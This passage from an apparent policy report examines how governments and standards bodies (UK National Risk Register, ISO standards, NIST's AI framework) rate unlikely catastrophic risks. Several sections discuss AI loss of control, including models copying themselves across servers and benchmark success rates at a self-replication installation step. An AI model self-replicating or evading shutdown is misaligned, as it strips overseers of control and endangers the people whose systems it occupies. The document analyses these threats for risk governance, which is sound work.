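But the decision looks poor even given what the managers knew in 2008. A 6% chance over 30 years is roughly one in 500 per year, about forty times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melts from all causes. Suppose that only one such earthquake in ten would have flooded the buildings, because the 15.7-metre estimate came from placing the fault in an unfavourable position, and that any such flood would have caused a melt. Even if the forecast had only a one-in-four chance of being right, the risk from this hazard alone would then have equalled the study's estimate for all causes. Seismologists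 could reasonably have put the chance that low or lower. Such doubt was a fair reason to delay a seawall while the civil engineers did their study, but not to leave every generator and battery for Units 1 to 4 where a single flood could reach them.

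## Britain's National Risk Register

A national government has to choose which hazards to plan for, among them floods, epidemics, terrorist attacks and blackouts. British officials make that choice in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2008 they have also published a version for emergency planners and businesses, the National Risk Register. The newest edition came out in July 2026. It covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

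Councils, emergency services and government departments plan around this list. Each risk on it has an owner, a written scenario and a score, all of which a risk left off the list may lack.

### How a risk gets onto the list

Officials ask departments, scientific advisers, public agencies, universities and industry to suggest emergencies for the register. To be included, an emergency must be serious and plausible enough. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017) included only events that would cause a civil emergency and that, on the evidence, "could plausibly happen within the next five years".

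Outsiders can't tell from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) how improbable an event must be to fail that test. Its lowest probability band is "under 0.2%", with no lower limit, whereas in 2015 the lowest band on the published risk matrix began at one in 20,000 over five years. A low probability doesn't by itself exclude a risk. The 2025 edition includes a civil nuclear accident, which is among the least likely of its catastrophic risks.

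Each risk has a lead government department, which drafts the scenario and estimates how likely it is. For accidents and natural hazards, the department uses data, modelling and expert judgement. For attacks, analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets. Expert panels challenge the results, and each score has a confidence rating. Likelihood and impact have separate scales from 1 to 5. The table shows three of the many measures of impact.

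| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step up the scale for deaths is roughly a fivefold increase, but the scale ends at 5, so an explosion that kills 1,100 people and a pandemic that kills 750,000 get the same score. Officials also score other kinds of harm, including harm to essential services, security and the environment, and those scales end at 5 too.

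The likelihood score depends on how far ahead the assessors look. If an event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening at least once is just under 1% over two years, about 2.5% over five and about 9.5% over twenty. The same event would therefore score 2, 3 or 4 on the current scale, depending on which of these periods the assessors used.

Until 2019 the government kept two risk assessments, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024). One covered domestic emergencies over five years, and the other covered broader security risks over twenty. Officials merged them in 2019 into a single assessment that covered only two years. They later went back to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept two for attacks, on the grounds that malicious threats can change much faster.

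That reason is sensible, but the matrix is harder to read when two-year and five-year risks share the same grid. A 4% chance of a cyber attack within two years is about 2% a year, while a 4% chance of a dam collapse within five years is about 0.8% a year. Both risks appear in the same column, though the cyber attack is two and a half times as likely in any given year.

### One scenario has to stand for many

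Nobody can plan for every possible flood, so the department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The 2025 edition defines this as the worst plausible form the risk could take, "once highly unlikely variations have been discounted". The scenario, which is not a forecast, is meant to be bad enough to stretch the emergency services without making them prepare for something implausible.

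So officials filter for likelihood twice, once when they choose the risks and again when they choose which version of each risk to assess. The second filter is much less visible, because a reader who sees "pandemic" on the list will naturally assume that the government has thought about pandemics in general, when it may have thought hard about only one kind.

The government has a decent reason for working this way. It wants a representative set of emergencies, not a complete list, so that planners can work out the common consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or a loss of power, and build capabilities that help whatever the cause. A stock of generators, for example, is useful after a storm or a cyber attack. The approach fails when two emergencies with similar consequences need different action to stop them.

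Officials write extra scenarios for a risk when the impacts or the planning would differ substantially. Flooding has three, covering coastal, river and surface water flooding. Officials also merge some sensitive risks into groups and plot only the average score. If one risk in a group of two had an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1, and the other had an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 5, the group would appear as a moderate risk of moderate likelihood, which describes neither of them.

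Volcanoes show how much a second scenario can add to a risk assessment. In April 2010, ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days. Iceland's volcanoes were already known, but the national assessment did not include volcanic ash, as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted in its 2011 report on scientific advice in emergencies. Afterwards the government added eruptions to the list, including a scenario different from the 2010 eruption.

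The 2015 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* rates two kinds of volcanic eruption. It gives an explosive eruption, which throws ash into flight paths, a chance of between one in 20 and one in two over five years, with an impact of 2. It gives an effusive eruption, which pours out lava and gas, a lower chance, between one in 200 and one in 20, but a higher impact, 3. A planner who had drawn the scenario only from the 2010 crisis would have prepared for grounded aircraft but not for poisonous gas. The 2025 edition again has a single volcanic entry, with other forms of eruption as variations on it.

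### Two disease scenarios, and the gap between them

Pandemic influenza topped the British assessments from 2005 until COVID-19 arrived. Matt Hancock's first-day briefing as health secretary in 2018, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reproduces, described it as the government's highest risk. Officials put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. They estimated 750,000 deaths in a reasonable worst case.

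The 3% is the annual chance of any influenza pandemic, mild or severe, while the 750,000 deaths are for a very severe one. As the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) pointed out, the three pandemics behind the 3% differed in severity, and the swine flu of 2009 fell well short of the worst case. Multiplying the figures gives 22,500 expected deaths a year, which overstates the risk unless every pandemic is a worst case. If anything, the government was erring towards caution about influenza. It was also right not to relax after swine flu turned out to be mild.

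New diseases had their own entry, with a very different scenario. The first two columns of figures below come from the 2015 edition. The ratings are from its first chapter, and the infections and deaths are from the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*.

| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease | COVID-19 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance over five years | 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 | It happened |
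| Impact score | 5 | 3 | Not rated beforehand |
| People infected | Half the population | About 2,000 | Most of the population |
| Deaths | 20,000 to 750,000 | About 100 | Over 230,000 by the end of 2023 |

The 2017 edition kept the two entries separate and again estimated that an emerging disease could kill up to about 100 people. COVID-19 reached Britain just over two years later and killed more than 200,000 people there.

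The figure of 100 British deaths was a reasonable worst case for a disease that behaved like SARS, the recent example given in the 2015 edition. SARS, a coronavirus, spread to many countries in 2003 and killed fewer than 800 people worldwide before health authorities contained it. Officials rated both the new-disease and influenza scenarios sensibly enough on their own terms, but they assumed in the first that a new disease would stay containable, and in the second that a disease able to infect half the country would be influenza. Neither scenario covered a virus as new as SARS that spread as easily as flu.

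The government defends the lack of a third scenario by saying that it expected a plan for pandemic influenza to overlap considerably with a plan for any other airborne disease. That is fair on capacity, because the influenza scenario was deadlier than COVID-19 turned out to be. A health service truly prepared for it would have had plenty of beds and mortuary space.

The overlap was weaker when it came to stopping the disease. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts in England, lists five flaws that the inquiry found in the assessment of risk. The first two were that planners relied too much on the influenza scenario and that they concentrated on coping with a disease's impact rather than preventing its spread. These flaws are linked, because planners who assume an influenza that nobody can hold back will buy antiviral drugs and plan for deaths. A coronavirus scenario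 would have led them to consider mass testing, contact tracing and quarantine. The other three were that officials neglected how one emergency sets off another, missed long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people, and did too little to connect the assessment with a strategy.

In *Module 1*, the inquiry cited SARS and MERS, a related coronavirus, as evidence that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024), a blog's account of the findings, quotes the inquiry's verdict that leaving out such a scenario was "a fundamental error" of the health department and the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment. The inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, since it knew which kind of virus had come. But SARS was in the register, so the assessors only had to ask what would happen if the next such virus spread more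 easily.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have tested the assumption they shared with London by making separate assessments, but they mostly copied London's work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that Scotland's only risk assessment, from 2018, was the British document with Scottish population figures substituted. Wales had no national risk register of its own. Northern Ireland prepared assessments in 2009 and 2013 and did not update them again before the pandemic.

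### What critics proposed, and what the government accepted

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee on risk planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee thought that two years was too short a period for assessing risks and that the government kept too much of its assessment secret. It wanted the government to publish by default and to appoint a chief risk officer. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment method for the Cabinet Office, argued for using several scenarios per risk and for giving more weight to impact and preparedness than to estimates of likelihood, which are often unreliable for rare events.

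The government accepted part of this. It lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, and it created a head of resilience instead of a chief risk officer. It also published many more risks. CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023), from a British think tank on extreme risks, counts 89 in the 2023 edition, against 38 in 2020. The Cabinet Office replaced the influenza scenario with one for a more generic pandemic.

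It also dropped the fixed two-year assessment cycle. Departments can now update a risk whenever the evidence changes, which in principle is a great improvement. The first results were modest. Between August 2023 and January 2025, officials made substantive changes to 11 entries, and several of these changes only revised a scenario.

The UK has been slow to move away from single scenarios. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended in 2024 that the UK's governments stop relying on them and assess a wider range. A year later the UK government (2025) promised to review the method, reported that it had set up five groups of outside experts with three more to come, and began a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to test the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. The government rejected the inquiry's proposal to abolish the system of lead departments for the largest emergencies,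 arguing that departments have the expertise and the contacts. Instead, it had the Cabinet Office share the lead.

The review was still under way a year after that. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) lists multiple scenarios among the options under consideration, with changes expected from 2027, seven years after the pandemic began. Meanwhile, the 2025 register has four scenarios for animal diseases, including one for African horse sickness, but only one for human pandemics. Health service planners can also use an assessment published by UKHSA, the government's health security agency, which includes a novel coronavirus pandemic as one of its scenarios.

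The 2026 register puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", at 5–25% over five years, and planners assume that up to half the population falls ill. Officials have not made a similar estimate for AI, though they can make one for a disease that nobody has seen.

### Why AI has no score

The UK government's 2026 guide divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are discrete events that need a sudden emergency response, such as a major fire, while chronic risks are continuous challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government classes AI as chronic, together with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. The 2026 edition does mention AI, but as something that makes other emergencies worse. The guide's example is cyber attacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and easier for newcomers to launch.

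The register stopped covering chronic risks after its 2020 edition. The UK government now covers 26 of them in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* uses workshops and future scenarios instead of likelihood scores, on the grounds that probabilities are less effective for systemic, enduring problems. That is reasonable for much of what the AI entry covers, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and disinformation, because it makes little sense to ask how likely AI is within five years.

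But some AI risks would be events. The entry links AI to attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and warns that progress could outpace safety measures, but it has no scenario for loss of control. If a model were copying itself from server to server faster than people could remove it, the government would need an emergency response that week, so the risk would meet the government's own definition of acute.

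In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister replied that AI is classed as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026). He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control, but he gave no rating for that risk and no date for reviewing it.

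Jarvis had answered a question about climate tipping points in much the same way a few months earlier. He replied that the register deals with acute events "likely to occur over the next two-five years" (Jarvis, 2025, *Climate Change*). Read literally, that would exclude most of the events in the register, some of which have less than a 0.2% chance of occurring.

Ownership is also less clear for a chronic risk. Every entry in the national assessment has a lead department responsible for it. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* names none, and it lists mitigations with a caution that they may not represent current policy. The science department presumably owns the loss-of-control entry in its own register. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, an answer about the department's national security risks, the minister Narayan (2025) explains that senior managers there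 receive regular reports on its risks and that an audit committee examines them. Outsiders can't see what conclusions they reach about AI. In April 2026 four MPs, Berry, Collins and colleagues (2026), asked the government to give Parliament and the public its analysis for managing the chronic technology risks, including AI.

The *Chronic Risks Analysis* calls itself a "snapshot in time", and officials plan a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could last until July 2029. Its AI entry reports that the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months. Even at half that speed, it would grow at least 64-fold between July 2025 and July 2029. Officials assess attacks over two years because threats from attackers change quickly. By that reasoning, AI should be among the first risks reviewed, but classifying it as chronic has put it on the government's slowest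 timetable.

A newer rule partly makes up for this by requiring the owners of acute risks to show, whenever the UK government updates the register, how chronic risks such as AI contribute to the emergencies they are responsible for. This should work well for cyber attacks, because a department already has a scenario to revise. It does little for a danger that has no acute entry. Climate change is chronic, but floods, heatwaves and wildfires each have their own scenario, score and owner. By contrast, neither the 2025 register nor the additions officials list for 2026 includes an emergency in which people lose control of an AI system, so no owner has to review whether it has become more likely.

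The best reason for leaving loss of control out of the register is that any probability would be close to a guess. Past pandemics give a rough idea of how often to expect an unknown Disease X, but loss of control has no such record. Officials could still write the scenario, name an owner, assess the impact and give a very wide range for the likelihood. The register already prints uncertainty lines around its scores. The Royal Academy of Engineering's advice to plan from impact and preparedness would suit this case particularly well, because planners don't need to agree on how likely thousands of rogue AI copies are before finding out whether anybody knows how to shut them down.

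## International risk standards and the US AI Risk Management Framework

British officials wrote their own rules for choosing which emergencies to plan for, but companies that build or use AI can adopt a published standard. The best-known standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and a US government agency has written a framework specifically for AI. These documents explain in detail how to rate a risk, but most let each organisation decide how unlikely a harm must be before managers may set it aside.

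### Who sets the threshold

ISO 31000 is the general standard for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a definition that Ziosi and colleagues note covers opportunities as well as harms. Managers set their own limit on how much risk to accept, and after comparing a risk with that limit, they may decide to do nothing further. The standard is guidance, written with "should" instead of "shall", so a company can hardly violate it.

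It does include some advice about untreated risks. If an organisation can't treat a risk, or if treatment doesn't reduce it enough, managers should record the risk and keep it under review. This advice is for risks that somebody wanted to treat, and it doesn't clearly extend to those that managers ranked too low to treat, which make up most of a typical backlog.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI and lets the organisation set the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems, which do one job. Unlike the maker of a program that reads X-rays, the maker of a general-purpose model can't list most of the ways it might hurt someone. Auditors can certify a company against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which requires new risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are coming. The company chooses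 the intervals, but an auditor can at least object if it skips a review it scheduled.

By contrast, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for committees that write safety standards, defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A committee writing a standard for lawnmowers turns those values into specific requirements, such as how quickly the blade must stop. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent, although European committees are drafting prEN 18228, a risk management standard for high-risk AI systems.

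ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer set the criteria, but its language is binding and regulators check compliance. Before the analysis begins, the manufacturer must write down how it will decide whether to accept a risk whose probability nobody can estimate. The analysts then list the possible consequences of each such risk and judge it on those. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor, among other things, whether the state of the art has changed. An AI company working this way could not leave a catastrophic risk out of its evaluation just because nobody could estimate its probability.

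### Two rules that leave less to the company

In aviation, the regulators set the limit, which is one failure in a billion flight-hours for each type of catastrophic system failure. They started from past records, which suggested roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of them due to aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million flight-hours for all system failures together. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has around 100 ways to suffer a catastrophic system failure, and divided that limit equally among them.

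Setting a limit on the total risk first would have flagged the backlog of twenty risks in the earlier example. A company that will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of disaster from all twenty together should allow each of them about 0.05%. At 0.5% each, every one of them would exceed its share.

The aviation rule also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, and if the likelihood is unknown, the regulator withholds approval rather than setting the risk aside. If a regulator applied this rule to AI, no developer could release a frontier model, because these models are too poorly understood for anyone to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Aircraft manufacturers can meet the requirement because engineers have measured how often pumps and valves break.

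They have no such figures for software. A faulty program doesn't wear out; the bug is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the program receives an input that triggers it. Aviation regulators therefore require more rigorous development and testing for software whose failure would have worse consequences, instead of asking for a failure rate.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires analysts to set the probability of a software failure at 100% if it is one of the events that could lead to a hazard. They may still estimate the probability of the other events, such as a nurse noticing the wrong dose in time. The more severe the harm that could still occur despite safeguards outside the software, the stricter the required development process.

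In the earlier self-replication example, Claude Opus 4 succeeded at the installation step 6% of the time, and the four probabilities in the chain multiplied to 0.006%. The medical rule would treat that step as certain, which makes the product 0.1%, about seventeen times higher. An analyst who had used 0.1% in May 2025 would not have had to correct it when Opus 4.6 succeeded at the step 81% of the time.

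A risk of 0.1% is below a 1% threshold, so managers might still defer it. But they could no longer justify the deferral by the weakness of current models, which is the reason most likely to stop being true. The rule has a limit, because the other three figures in the chain are also guesses, and an analyst who set them all at 100% would conclude that disaster is certain. If analysts did that for every AI risk, all the risks would come out equal, and nobody could use the results to set priorities.

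| Standard or rule | Who sets the threshold | What happens to an AI risk of unknown likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation | Managers rate it as they see fit |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Committees, guided by society's values | It has no limit until a committee writes one |
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer, with regulators checking | Analysts judge it by its consequences |
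| Aviation rules | The regulator | The product waits until the maker proves the risk is small |
| IEC 62304 | The manufacturer, for everything except the software step | Analysts treat the software failure as certain |

### The American framework, clause by clause

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. The framework has four functions, GOVERN, MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE, which are divided into 72 short clauses that each describe a result an organisation should achieve. NIST says that the clauses are not a checklist and that users may choose among them.

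Like ISO, NIST does not set the threshold for acceptable risk. It states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves where no law or industry guideline applies. It also expects tolerances to change as AI systems and social norms change.

These are the clauses that matter most for a deferred risk:

| Clause | What an organisation following it does |
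|---|---|
| MAP 5.1 | Estimates the likelihood and size of each identified impact, using expected use, past use of similar systems, incident reports, outside feedback or other data |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Chooses ways to measure the risks, most significant first, and documents those it will not or cannot measure |
| MEASURE 3.1 | Regularly identifies and tracks existing, unanticipated and emerging risks |
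| MEASURE 3.2 | Considers ways to track risks that are hard to assess with current techniques |
| MANAGE 1.2 | Ranks documented risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available |
| MANAGE 1.3 | Plans a response to each high-priority risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept |
| MANAGE 1.4 | Documents the remaining risk for buyers and users |
| GOVERN 1.5 | Plans periodic reviews and decides how often to hold them |

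The evidence listed in MAP 5.1 is mainly about the past, so a risk that has never caused an incident, in a kind of system that nobody has used before, will get a low likelihood or none at all. The list also includes "other data", which could include tests of what a model can do, such as RepliBench. A developer of frontier models would have to rely heavily on these tests.

MEASURE 1.1 produces a written backlog of unmeasured risks, which is better than an unwritten one because a later reader can find the entry. But the clause treats risks that an organisation "will not" measure like those it "cannot" measure, although the two need different follow-up. Before RepliBench existed, a company could fairly have listed self-replication among the risks it had no good way to measure. Once the tests were available, leaving it unmeasured was a choice, but the clause doesn't require anyone to update the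 entry.

NIST rightly warns that failing to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low. But under MANAGE 1.2, managers need a likelihood to rank the risk. A manager who has measured a 5% chance of fraud, but has no likelihood for another risk, will probably fund the work on fraud. NIST's introduction to the MANAGE function makes this more likely, since it describes allocating resources to "mapped and measured risks".

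MANAGE 1.3 then requires a response only to high-priority risks. The response can be to accept the risk, but someone must at least decide to do so. An organisation can follow every clause without deciding how to respond to a low-priority risk.

In MANAGE 1.4, NIST defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". This includes deferred risks, so buyers and users should hear about them. Other people get no notice, including anyone whose server a runaway model might copy itself onto.

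MEASURE 3.1, MEASURE 3.2 and GOVERN 1.5 come closest to reopening a deferred risk. MEASURE 3.2 is the most relevant because it covers risks that are hard to assess, but an organisation satisfies it by considering ways to track them, such as key risk indicators, which give early warning that a risk is growing. Under GOVERN 1.5, the organisation reviews its risk management process "and its outcomes" as often as it chooses, and a conscientious reviewer would take the outcomes to include the list of deferred risks. Elsewhere, NIST tells users to keep mapping risks as capabilities evolve, but no clause names an event, such as a new model or a surprising test result, after which they must reassess a deferred risk. The whole framework is also voluntary.

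Two other passages give severity much more weight. NIST says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent prioritisation. It also says that where an AI system presents unacceptable risks, including cases where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks well enough. When this instruction applies depends on what "present" means. If it means that somebody has identified a catastrophic scenario, the frontier developers should all have stopped years ago. If it means that the catastrophe is reasonably likely, the passage needs a threshold for likelihood, which NIST leaves to the developer.

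### The argument over unlikely catastrophes

Some readers of NIST's March 2022 draft of the framework wanted it to do more about unlikely disasters. *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022), a post on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called for such risks to be a central element. It cited COVID-19 as a warning about failing to prepare, and gave examples such as cyberattacks on AI systems that help run power grids or hospitals. It argued that the framework's contents mattered even though it was voluntary, because insurers and courts might come to treat following NIST's guidance as part of due care. If they did, developers would not be expected to address risks that the guidance left out.

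The final text only partly addresses unlikely catastrophes. NIST acknowledges in its summary that AI risks can be low-probability and high-impact, and later notes that some risks "may be latent at a given point in time" and grow as systems evolve. The passage about halting development covers catastrophic risks. But the framework has no separate procedure for an unlikely catastrophe, which is ranked in the same way as any other risk. NIST also cautions that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive and that unrealistic expectations can waste scarce resources. This warning is sensible for a small firm using a chatbot, but less helpful to a company that trains the most capable models, because unlikely outcomes may account for much of the expected harm from those models.

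To try to fill the gap, Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote a supplementary profile that adapts the framework to general-purpose models. They first published it in 2023 and updated it in 2025. Under MAP 5.1, they want developers to ask whether a model could have severe or catastrophic impacts, including through similar failures in many places at once. For MEASURE 1.1 and 3.2, they advise tracking important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. This is much firmer than "considering" how to track them, but both the profile and the framework are voluntary.

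NIST promised a formal review of the framework by 2028, five years after publication, but has started early. By July 2026 it had posted a notice on its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that a revised version was in progress. Until that version appears, companies have the text of January 2023, which predates almost all the evidence on self-replication. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had asked for the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes have no bearing on how developers should treat risks they can't measure.

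### How likely do experts think catastrophe is?

All these procedures work better if someone can estimate how likely a risk is. The largest recent attempt to do that for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. There were three rounds, and 214 experts completed them all.

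The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from biased performance to AI-assisted weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how bad they thought the harm would be over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that companies and governments would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

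A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Under the first assumption, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The five risks below had the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
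|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, including self-proliferation | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

MIT's project summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established risk frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require someone to reduce it. That is true where a regulator sets the limit, as in aviation or nuclear power, but under ISO 31000 or NIST's framework a company could decide that the same risk was tolerable.

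The definition of catastrophe is loose, because either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage qualifies. American regulators typically value a life saved at around $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the other threshold. An expert who expected a wave of expensive cyberattacks and one who expected an engineered plague could therefore both have answered 20%. The researchers chose $100 billion only after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

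The experts' estimates may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they surveyed specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered through a public form, and that people who choose to answer such surveys may be more worried than their peers. A fifth of the 826 experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues' nominations took part. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse event that kills around 800 million people.

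The format of the question could also have raised the estimates. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each. Even with precautions, all 24 risks were estimated at above 5%, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups than for others. That is a serious problem, but it is hard to picture it killing a million people or costing $100 billion within five years.

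The figures also can't be added together. The researchers warn against combining them as if the risks were independent, because the risks probably rise and fall together. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI-designed bioweapon could belong under either of the first two headings in the table.

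The survey's more basic weakness for sorting risks is that its estimates are so close together. With precautions, all 24 risks fall between 5% and roughly 12%, so each would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood on the scale of Britain's National Risk Register. A manager who trusted the numbers completely would have good reason to act on all 24 risks and little help in choosing which to defer.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

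Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton University, had argued a year earlier that governments should not use numbers like these at all. Their paper, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is about human extinction, a much more extreme outcome than the ones in the survey, but most of its reasoning applies to any unprecedented catastrophe.

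A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to losing control of a superhuman AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for large asteroids using the frequency of small impacts and the physics of big ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how people will govern it. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements about AI differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave estimates close to zero.

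Comparing forecasters' track records doesn't settle this for rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The second forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, ten thousand times too high. But the two differ only on events less likely than 1%, and even there the difference barely affects their scores. To be 95% sure of telling which forecaster was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

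They also see reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules set an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high. They accept forecasting as research and think it might help companies, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom because of it. In their view, "simply surveying a bunch of researchers and presenting aggregate numbers is misinformative", and policymakers should ignore the result.

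The Delphi survey did somewhat more than that, since the experts had to weigh each other's reasons and the researchers published their data. Its questions also cover only the period to 2030, and a few of the risks, such as cybercrime, have a historical record. But the objection still mostly holds for the risks at the top of the table, which are the ones most like loss of control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that estimates are especially hard to calibrate where there are no historical rates.

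Defenders of forecasting answer that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, in vaguer words. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has estimated its probability, but readers can't tell whether that means one in a hundred or one in a million. Defenders also argue that a change in a forecast can be more useful than the forecast itself. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Nobody could have known in December whether 34% was right, but a doubling in two months was a good reason to reassess the risk. Even a badly calibrated forecast could trigger a review in this way, provided that similar people answer the same question each time.

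A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, they can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor make that claim in the essay and promise to argue for it later.

Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent work relies less on probability estimates. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives no probabilities and recommends that governments try to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also from the Institute, they accept that precaution can be warranted but want stronger justification for restrictions that rest on anticipated harm, fall on companies instead of on the people misusing their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They would rather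 pay to find and fix security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, which is worth doing whether the chance of an AI-assisted attack is 1% or 20%. They concede that the American government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming", so measures that don't depend on a probability can end up in a backlog too.

Part of the dispute comes from using one figure for two kinds of uncertainty. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that remains even when people understand the process, as with a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough. A 5% risk might describe a machine that fails one time in twenty, or it might be the guess of someone who has little idea. More study won't change the machine's figure much, and a manager can decide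 whether to accept the risk. But a single good experiment could change the guess a lot. If a risk register records which kind of 5% it is, the next reader can judge whether it is worth checking again.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these probabilities are guesses, so is any judgment that a risk is unlikely enough to defer. A manager can't reject a 10% estimate as baseless and then rely on an equally baseless estimate of under 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem for governments by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle in a democracy. That principle doesn't justify an AI company skipping another test on its own model, because the test restricts nobody and might replace the guess with a measurement.

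## Foreseeable risk in European AI law

NIST's framework and the ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds any company that sells AI in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Two parts of the act determine which risks a company must look for and which it may ignore.

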